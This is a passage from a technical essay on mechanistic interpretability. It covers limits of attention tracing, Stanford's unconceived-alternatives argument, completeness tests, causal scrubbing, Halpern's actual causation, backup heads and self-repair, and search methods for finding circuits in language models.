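The new method has gaps too. It explains a head's attention score for each position, but the share of attention a position receives depends on its score relative to the others, and the researchers still had to look by hand for reasons why a head did *not* attend elsewhere. They also replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. These accumulated less error than the alternatives, but effects passing through MLPs no longer added up in a simple way.

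Work in 2026 has added more of attention's computation to the candidate set. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the matching step into a few interpretable components. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention layers with sparse units, much as transcoders replace MLPs. The OpenMOSS research group combined these units with transcoders into "complete replacement models", whose graphs include nodes for attention and list the feature pairs behind each of those nodes. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

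Researchers still freeze attention patterns. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes them and traces only the 7,500 most influential features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) also treats attention as a constant. This is reasonable when the interesting part of a computation happens in the MLPs, but a researcher has to know in advance that it does.

### Unconceived alternatives

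The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists regularly overlook good theories simply because nobody has thought of them. His target is eliminative inference, in which we accept a hypothesis because we have ruled out its competitors. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, a seminar handout, traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether we could ever dare to say that no other hypothesis was imaginable. Stanford's argument runs roughly as follows:

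1. Eliminative inference is reliable only if the hypotheses under consideration include all the plausible ones.
2. Throughout history, scientists failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their own day supported about as well as the theories they accepted.
3. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.
4. So we should not believe a fundamental theory merely because it beat the rivals we could think of.

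Heredity is one of Stanford's main cases. Darwin proposed that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes Stanford's argument as combining two older arguments, that the evidence may fit several theories equally well and that many successful past theories turned out to be false. Votsis objects that Stanford's standard for a genuine rival is too weak, since a theory can meet it even when no evidence is available. The objection has less force for neural networks, because rival accounts of a network usually disagree about the result of some intervention that researchers can carry out.

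Researchers use eliminative inference whenever they propose a few algorithms and test which one a network follows. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the network's actual causal structure.

Kamath and colleagues found an example when they asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, yes or no. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Instead, one set of heads, which they named concordance heads, attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit, and another set, the discordance heads, does so when they don't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one only in the input to these heads' matching step was enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no".

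The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A feature for numbers separated by 5 matched the 5 in the question, and the model again did not seem to compute the sum first. Someone testing only "compute, then compare" against "guess" would have left this mechanism out of the candidate set.

The couplets similarly surprised Lindsey and colleagues, who had expected the model to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line. They argue that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, which is a reason to start from a graph of everything the tool can detect instead of a short list of guesses.

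These cases support Stanford's premise that experts overlook possibilities. Darwin, however, could not calculate what fraction of heredity his theory left for an unknown alternative to explain. In a network, we know the whole activation, so we can subtract a dictionary's reconstruction from it and measure what the dictionary leaves out. We can also delete this remainder, or patch it in from another prompt, and measure the effect on the output.

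This advantage applies to missing features much more than to missing algorithms, because a model with a small reconstruction error can still use the wrong algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function on other inputs. In the $u \times v$ example, a transcoder trained only on prompts where $v$ is 1 can learn "output equals $u$". Its error is zero on those prompts but $-u$ when $v$ is 0.

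A transcoder can also match every output of the network while computing it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies this in a toy network whose logical steps are known in advance. Suppose a network first checks whether $A$ and $B$ are both true, and then checks whether that result and $C$ are both true. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature for "$A$, $B$ and $C$" and write its effect straight into the later layer. The outputs match, but the intermediate step is missing from the explanation. The paper found that the usual penalties for using many features can encourage this, since one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. There is preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes produce sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

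Interventions can expose such a mismatch. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised error was about 0.4, and the disagreement grew with each further layer. The reconstruction error could not have revealed this disagreement, because the two models agree exactly on the unmodified prompt by construction.

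Stanford's argument is therefore much weaker against the claim that a set of features accounts for most of an activation, because we can check that claim without thinking of any alternative. It still applies in full to the claim that the network follows a particular algorithm.

### Completeness tests

Wang and colleagues tested whether their IOI circuit left anything out by damaging the circuit and the full model in the same way. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $F$ the measure of performance, then for every set $K$ of components in the circuit we should find

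$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$$

where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ ablated". If the damaged model does much better than the damaged circuit, something outside the circuit must be helping. The test is well suited to finding components that matter only when others fail, such as backup heads.

A version that needs less compute ablates the whole circuit, leaves the rest of the model running and checks that the behaviour disappears. Both senses of completeness differ from the completeness score of an attribution graph, which counts error nodes and requires no ablation.

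Both tests miss $v$ if they replace activations with their averages. If the circuit is $u$ alone, replacing everything else with its average leaves $v$ at 1, so the circuit works perfectly. Ablating $u$ makes the output constant, so the behaviour disappears. The circuit passes both tests, although the network's output depends on $v$ as much as on $u$. Completeness tests can find an omitted component if its activation varies across the test prompts or if it compensates when other components are ablated, but not if its activation stays constant throughout.

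These tests also don't show whether everything in the circuit belongs there. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections hardly affected how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit is a list of parts, but an explanation usually also includes a claim about what information each part carries. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, introduced a way to test such claims. If a hypothesis is right about what matters, we should be able to change everything else without harming performance.

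For example, suppose a hypothesis includes the claim that a certain head in the IOI circuit carries only the identity of the repeated name. On the Mary-and-John prompt, the experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt in which John is the repeated name, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. She does the same for every other part of the hypothesis, working back from the model's output and choosing replacements that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. For components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, she uses activations from a random prompt. If the head's output also contains the name's position, and later heads use that position, performance will fall.

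The result is usually a percentage of loss recovered, where loss is a measure of how bad the model's predictions are:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The model's own loss corresponds to 100%, and the loss when outputs are matched with random inputs corresponds to zero.

Causal scrubbing can show that a hypothesis omits a cause, even one nobody has named, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose $v$ is 0 on 10% of the prompts, regardless of $u$, and someone proposes that only $u$ matters. The experimenter replaces $v$ with its value on a random prompt. The old and new values differ with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$, so the output will be wrong on about 18% of the prompts where $u$ isn't zero.

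If $v$ is 0 on only one prompt in a thousand, the figure drops to about 0.2%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If $v$ is 1 on every prompt, each replacement is identical to the original and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Drawing replacements from the test prompts keeps the activations realistic, but it also limits the test to the variation in those prompts.

A hypothesis can also pass because it rules out very little. If it holds that every activation matters in full detail, the experimenter has nothing to replace, so the model runs unchanged and recovers 100% of the loss. In less extreme cases, which are common, a hypothesis describes one part of the model precisely and treats another as a box that passes on whatever it receives. An algorithm that nobody has thought of can operate inside that box without lowering the score.

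## Redundant, backup and opposing components

Removing a component can leave the output unchanged even if the component produced it. Another component may have been doing the same job, or may take over once the first is removed. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about similar cases, usually ones involving people.

### Two throwers and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and neither ever misses. If the rocks arrive together, either alone would have been enough to break the bottle, which is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and so prevents Billy's from breaking it, which is called preemption.

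Under the usual legal test, the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails this test in both stories, because the bottle would have broken anyway. People may disagree about that result when the rocks arrive together, but it is plainly wrong when Suzy's arrives first. Ablating a component is a but-for test, so it can go wrong in the same way.

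In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that applies the but-for test in altered circumstances. Had Billy not thrown, the bottle would have broken with Suzy's throw and survived without it. But the same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause too, so they had to restrict which circumstances count, and other researchers kept finding counterexamples. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced the restrictions with a simpler rule. We may hold other variables at the values they actually had, but we may not give them new ones. On this version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $Y = y$ if three conditions hold:

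1. $X = x$ and $Y = y$ both happened.
2. There are other values $x'$, and a (possibly empty) set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that

$$Y_{\,do(X=x',\;W=w)}(u) \neq y$$

3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Here $u$ is the input, and $X$ can be one variable or several. If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. People who work on networks call the variables in $W$ witnesses.

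*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) gives the equations for the bottle:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

If we take away Suzy's throw and hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. If we take away Billy's throw, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle breaks, whatever else we hold at its actual value, so his throw is not a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) lists every cause in this model. No single variable passes the but-for test, although four pairs do. The only actual causes are Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle.

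Whether we can identify which throw was the cause depends on whether the model has a variable for whose rock hit. *Causes and Explanations* points out that if the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, its equation is the same for both stories, so we cannot use it to tell which throw was the cause. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two throws are then jointly a cause, and each is part of a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, treat two arsonists in a dry forest the same way. Either match would have been enough to burn the forest down, so we would have to remove both to save it. Halpern suggests that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in this sense. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best we can do is show that a definition is useful.

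### Two small networks

Both stories carry over to networks. Take two networks in which every activation is 0 or 1 and the output is $\max(a, b)$. In both, $a$ copies the input $u$. In the redundant network, $b$ copies it too. In the backup network, $b$ switches on only if the input is on and $a$ is off:

$$\text{redundant: } b = u, \qquad\qquad \text{backup: } b = \max(0,\; u - a)$$

With $u = 1$, the results are:

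| | Redundant: $a$, $b$ → output | Backup: $a$, $b$ → output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| $a$ ablated | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| $b$ ablated | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Both ablated | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| $a$ ablated, $b$ held at its normal value | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both networks give the same outputs in the first four rows, so someone who only ablates components and watches the output cannot tell them apart. The last row distinguishes them. In the redundant network, holding $b$ at 1 changes nothing, and $a$ and $b$ jointly cause the output. In the backup network, holding $b$ at 0 shows that the output depended on $a$, so $a$ is an actual cause by itself and $b$ isn't part of any cause.

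Turning $a$ off while holding $b$ off tests whether the output of this run came by way of $a$, because $b$ keeps doing what it did in that run. The backup network never has both off on its own when the input is on, so one might object that forcing it into this state tells us little about how it works. The objection is fair if we want to predict what would happen if $a$ really failed, because $b$ would then switch on.

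We can pin a backup only if it has its own variable. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, $A$ copies $B$, and $C$ is true if $A$ is true or if $A$ is false and $B$ is true. All three are true. Setting $A$ to false leaves $C$ true, because $C$'s equation contains the backup route. So $B$ is a cause of $C$, but $A$ is not. Suppose we now add a variable $D$ for the backup route, which is true when $A$ is false and $B$ is true. If we hold $D$ at its actual value, false, and set $A$ to false, $C$ becomes false. $A$ is now an actual cause of $C$, although we have only described the same system in more detail.

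### What noising and denoising miss

Activation patching offers another way to look for redundant components, because noising (patching corrupted activations into the clean run) and denoising (the reverse) miss different ones. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write the two effects as follows:

$$\text{noising}(M) = y(x) - y(x;\, M \leftarrow x'), \qquad \text{denoising}(M) = y(x';\, M \leftarrow x) - y(x')$$

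where $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $M \leftarrow x'$ means that the components in $M$ take their values from the run on $x'$.

Suppose the clean prompt has $u = 1$ and the corrupted one $u = 0$. The redundant network is an OR gate, since either component is enough. If we change its output to $\min(a, b)$, it becomes an AND gate, which needs both.

| | Noising $a$ | Noising $b$ | Denoising $a$ | Denoising $b$ |
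|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup network | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Noising one component at a time misses both parts of an OR gate, because the other part keeps the output on. Denoising one at a time misses both parts of an AND gate, because restoring one part doesn't turn the output on without the other. In the backup network, denoising finds the component that acted without holding other components fixed. The backup is off on both prompts, so patching it has no effect in either direction.

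Running both tests is therefore better than running one, but a slightly larger network defeats them both. Let the output be on if $a$ and $b$ are both on, or if $c$ and $d$ are both on:

$$y = \max\big(\min(a,b),\; \min(c,d)\big)$$

All four components are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Noising any one of them leaves the other side working, and denoising any one leaves its partner off. Every single-component score is therefore zero in both directions, even though these four components produce the whole effect. To find them, we would have to patch two at a time, and the right two depend on the direction. Noising requires one component from each side, such as $a$ and $c$, while denoising requires both components from one side, such as $a$ and $b$.

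We also can't add up the effects of single components to get the effect of a group. In the OR gate, the effects of noising each component alone sum to 0, but noising both together has an effect of 1. In the AND gate, the single effects sum to 2, but the joint effect is again 1.

### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over "John". When they ablated the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads in later layers took over part of the copying. They called these later heads backup name mover heads and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too much on any one part.

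McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the predicted token's logit. The total effect is the change in that logit when we ablate the layer and let everything after it recompute. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

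A later attention layer partly compensated for the ablation by contributing more to the logit of the predicted token. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The rest of the compensation came from late MLPs, which lowered the logit less than they did in the normal run. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

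A network's robustness to damage is odd, because the damage never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would make robustness useful during training, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to the kind of general text on which models train. They defined self-repair as the gap between the two measures:

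$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found it in many later heads across several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

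Some of the repair came from a step that one would hardly call a component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Ablating a helpful head usually shrinks the stream to a smaller size $S'$, so the division magnifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

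Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the stream shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. The rescaling offsets more than a third of the drop without any other component responding. On average, it offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda present this figure as only a rough guide.

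More of the repair came from a few neurons that cancel part of an earlier head's effect, as McGrath and colleagues had seen whole MLPs do. If an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the difference of 0.7 looks like repair. The neurons that did this differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single clear explanation.

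The backup name movers reportedly move names in the intact model on more general text, so "backup" describes how these heads behave on the Mary-and-John prompts, not their general function.

### Pinning the later heads

In October 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied Halpern's idea of witnesses to attention heads. They add a set of later components, $W$, to the noising score and hold it at its clean values in both terms:

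$$\text{noising}(M;\,W) = y(x;\, W \leftarrow x) - y(x;\, M \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow x)$$

The first term is the clean output, because holding components at their clean values changes nothing in a clean run. In the second term, the same components are held at their clean values, so they cannot make up for the change to $M$.

They tried this on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task. They corrupted the prompts by replacing the second "John" with a third name, and measured the logit difference.

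| | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noising | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| With witnesses | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Ordinary noising ranks the backup heads above the name movers they are supposed to back up, but using the witnesses reverses the order. A researcher with only the first row might have left the name movers out of the circuit.

However, the backup heads must already support the right answer on ordinary prompts, because they score 0.74 with the name movers intact and 0.60 with witnesses pinned. In the backup network, by contrast, $b$ scores zero because it is off in the normal run. GPT-2 small seems to lie between our two small networks.

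The scores with witnesses are averages, because a researcher rarely knows in advance which later components to pin. Vaidyanathan and colleagues draw many sets of components to patch and many sets of witnesses, and average the effect over all the draws. They call this average the witness-integrated set effect. It is practical, but it loses something that Halpern's definition keeps. Consider a chain in which $a$ acts on the output only through a later component $m$. Ablating $a$ removes the output, but if we pin $m$, ablating $a$ has no effect. In the backup network it is the other way round, with an effect only when we pin $b$. If each draw pins the later component half the time, $a$ scores 0.5 in both networks:

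$$\text{chain: } \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.5, \qquad \text{backup: } \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1) = 0.5$$

Halpern's definition counts $a$ as a cause in both cases, because it requires only that *some* choice of witnesses reveals the dependence. Averaging over choices gives a component a lower score if it acts through other components.

This may be one reason witnesses did not always help. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, work by steering the name movers, so pinning the name movers would hide what they do. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the score to search for whole circuits, pinning every eligible witness made the circuits worse by all three of their measures on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it produced circuits more specific to their task, but those circuits were worse at reproducing the behaviour, and removing them disrupted it less. The paper does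 not explain the differences between models.

### Every ablation as a dose

All of these studies either remove a signal or leave it in place, so they can't show whether a later component switches on when the signal is gone or responds gradually to how much of it is left. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), also from October, varied the amount of signal.

They used four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The model reads a statement and answers "True" or "False". Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in one detail, such as the city where a landmark stands. In each model, one or two neurons account for slightly more than half of the difference in the verdict, and Ahmad and colleagues call these the core. If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$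 on its partner, then forcing it to a value $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it its partner's value. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one:

| Forced value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
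|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the neuron's signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one, although the experimenter meant to remove it from both. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large (up to 5.1 in these experiments) when the two activations are close together, because $\Delta$ is then small. Replacing the activation with its value on a random statement gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false.

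At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later direction $r$, such as a neuron or a part of an attention head, contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. Their claim is that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

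Here $\text{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and $\gamma_r$ is the effect of the core's signal on the direction's contribution. The paper calls $r$ a relay if $\gamma_r$ is positive and a counterweight if it is negative.

For one Mistral neuron, the fitted values are $\text{own} = -0.393$ and $\gamma = -0.398$. In the normal run, it lowers the correct verdict's lead by 0.79. With the core at dose 0, it lowers the lead by only 0.39, and at dose −1 it has almost no effect. The neuron opposes the verdict less when there is less of the core's signal to oppose, but it never helps the verdict at any of these doses. Researchers running an ablation study would record the change at dose 0 as a gain of about 0.4 and call it repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a weakening of existing opposition.

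The directions were chosen from the weights alone, by looking for ones that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the weights that read into a direction align with what the core writes. This suggests that the slopes reflect the network's wiring and aren't just an artifact of the measurement method.

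The count of 68 is limited evidence for a straight line, because a direction qualified if its slope was not zero, however badly the line fitted. For a few of them, the line explained only about a tenth of the variation. A quadratic curve predicted the contributions at doses of ½ and −½ with about one-sixth of the squared error. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the curvature is small and hardly alters the slopes. The experiment shows that the responses are smooth and roughly linear between doses of −1 and 1, and flatten out below −1.

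A component that responds gradually also doesn't necessarily oppose the verdict. The label "counterweight" requires only a negative slope, and some directions with that label support the verdict throughout. One in a Mistral attention head contributes about 0.22 in the normal run, 0.30 at dose 0 and 0.39 at dose −1. It is more like a backup that is already partly active in the normal run. The paper also allows for components that are inactive until an ablation activates them, like $b$ in the backup network, but its method of choosing directions by their vocabulary was not designed to find them.

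In GPT-2 small, the same researchers used two name movers in layer 9 as the core and examined the known circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. An eighth had a curved response that became straight when they also held another head fixed. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head that earlier work had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13, for one of the backup name movers.

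Taken with the witness scores, this suggests that two things hide the name movers' effect from ordinary noising. A suppressing head suppresses less when the name movers stop promoting "Mary", and backups that were already contributing contribute somewhat more. The first probably matters more, since its slope is seven times as steep, but the comparison is rough because the two studies corrupted the prompts differently. Rescaling, which mattered in the 2024 result, explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked on the true-or-false task. This does not contradict the earlier result, because they swapped signals instead of deleting them, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

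### The component that acted or the one that would have

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuitry that compensates when someone removes that layer. Rushing and Nanda similarly ask whether a head with a large direct effect is important or irrelevant if the network fully compensates for its removal.

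The component that acted explains why this run produced "Mary". Similarly, the output of 1 in the backup network came from $a$, and Billy's accuracy doesn't help explain why the bottle broke. The but-for test gets this wrong because it compares the actual run with one in which the backup behaves differently, and counts only the difference between the two as $a$'s effect. The backup does help explain why the model still answers "Mary" after damage to its name movers, just as Billy's accuracy helps explain why keeping Suzy at home would not have saved the bottle.

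Someone who wants to stop a behaviour still needs the but-for test, because deleting $a$ alone won't stop it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about circuits. A set of components can be enough to produce a behaviour, but backups elsewhere can preserve the behaviour when that set is removed. The best circuit for reproducing a behaviour may therefore differ from the best one to remove.

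Whether an opposing component is relevant depends on what we want to explain. The head that suppresses the predicted token helps explain why the logit difference on these prompts is about 3.6 and not larger. It doesn't help explain why the model predicted "Mary", because removing it would make "Mary" more probable.

In GPT-2 small, the backup components were already helping on these prompts, so the distinction between the component that acted and the one that would have acted only partly holds. An explanation of why the model predicts "Mary" leaves out part of the cause if it assumes the backups contribute only when other components fail.

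## The cost of searching over combinations

Ablating GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time takes 144 experiments, and ablating every pair takes 10,296. There are about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ sets of ten heads, and testing them all at a million sets per second would take about 24 years. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and about 3.3 × 10²³ sets of ten.

If effects simply added up, the ten heads with the largest individual effects would be the ten with the largest joint effect. But as with the OR and AND gates, the effect of patching two components together can include an interaction:

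$$E(a,b) = E(a) + E(b) + I(a,b)$$

A set of ten has 1,013 possible interactions, one for each subset of two or more. Here is a small network in which an interaction matters:

$$y = 10\,\min(1,\; a+b) + d$$

All three activations are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the clean output is 11. Either $a$ or $b$ is enough to supply the 10.

| Components patched with corrupted values | Fall in output |
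|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 |
| $d$ | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 10 |
| $a$ and $d$ | 1 |
| $b$ and $d$ | 1 |

The most damaging single component is $d$, but the most damaging pair doesn't include $d$. No ranking of the three components can therefore identify both the most damaging component and the most damaging pair, so a researcher has to search over sets or take a shortcut.

The oldest shortcut is to patch one component at a time and ignore interactions. It needs one forward pass for each component on each prompt, or 28,800 passes for GPT-2 small on 200 prompts. In the small network it misses $a$ and $b$, just as it misses both parts of an OR gate.

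### Pruning connections

In 2023 *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automated much of the work Wang and colleagues had done by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes its steps:

1. Draw the model as a graph of components and connections.
2. Start at the output and work backwards.
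3. At each connection, replace the clean activation with a corrupted one and measure how much the model's output changes.
4. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise keep it.

The search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step and never goes back. Suppose we use it on the small network with a threshold of 0.5, treating each component as a connection to the output. If we test $a$ first, removing it doesn't change the output, so we delete it. Removing $b$ then lowers the output by 10, so we keep it, and we keep $d$ too. The remaining components, $b$ and $d$, reproduce the full output of 11. If we had tested $b$ first, we would have ended up with $a$ and $d$.

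Pruning can find a set of components that works even when patching one component at a time misses most of that set. But pruning keeps only one of two redundant components, and which one it keeps depends on the order of testing. Small losses can also accumulate: a hundred deletions that each cause a loss of 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but together they would cause a loss of 40.

The review says ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for IOI and another task. The original paper makes the more cautious claim that ACDC recovered "most of" a circuit that earlier work had found.

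### Slopes in place of patches

ACDC needs a separate run for every connection, which becomes expensive in large models. Gradient methods replace each patch with an estimate. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying the slope by the change in the activation estimates the effect of patching:

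$$y(h) - y(h') \approx (h - h')\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the clean activation and $h'$ the corrupted one. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies this to connections. The number of passes no longer depends on the number of components.

The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, as it does with $d$. It can be badly wrong if the output levels off. Suppose the output is $\min(1, h)$ and the activation $h$ is 3. Replacing the 3 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

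A variant called EAP-IG averages the slopes at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. In the small network, the slope for $a$ is 10 while $a$ and $b$ are both below one half and 0 after that, so it averages 5, as does the slope for $b$. The scores are then 5, 5 and 1, which sensibly describes a network where $a$ and $b$ have the same effect. But EAP-IG has performed less well on real models than this example suggests.

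### Ablating a growing group

Another approach builds up a set of heads to remove. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used it as a cross-check when looking for the heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They ablated every head by itself and kept the 30 with the largest effects. They then added heads to a set $S$ one at a time, each time choosing the head $h$ that caused the largest additional loss with the earlier choices still ablated:

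$$\text{gain}(h) = L(S \cup \{h\}) - L(S)$$

Here $L$ is the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. The search stopped when the gain fell below 5% of the first head's effect, or after ten heads, so it needed at most 255 joint ablations per prompt. Testing every set of ten heads from the pool of 30 would take about 30 million.

Kadir and colleagues point out that this search can detect a head's effect that redundancy would otherwise hide. If ablating $a$ alone lowered the output by 2, for example, the search would choose $a$ first and then find that also ablating $b$ lowered it by another 8. But in our small network the redundancy is complete, so the search picks $d$, finds that adding either $a$ or $b$ has no further effect, and stops. A head can also be left out of the pool of 30, because single-head ablation determines which heads are included.

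### JuntaLearner

In October 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. Each attention head has an inclusion score, initially zero, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to every head's score and select the $k$ heads with the highest totals. Do this several times to get several sets.
2. Optionally pin some later heads as witnesses.
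3. Patch each set with corrupted values and measure how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one falls.
4. Adjust the scores so that sets with large effects become more likely. Choosing a set is all-or-nothing and has no slope, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth approximation to the choice.
5. When the top of the ranking has settled, or the steps allotted to this size run out, reduce $k$ and continue.

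For GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. A set of 20 heads contains 190 pairs, so a single experiment can show that *some* pair in it matters. The smaller sets help identify which heads were responsible. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sizes run from 142 down to 7, so the algorithm never tests a head by itself.

The final inclusion scores are a poor basis for ranking heads, because the training procedure rescales each head's updates and largely erases differences in effect size. JuntaLearner instead ranks heads by the sum of their slopes recorded throughout training. It limits how much any one step can contribute to the sum, since a head may look important in one step only because of the other heads drawn with it. The circuit of size k consists of the top k heads in the ranking.

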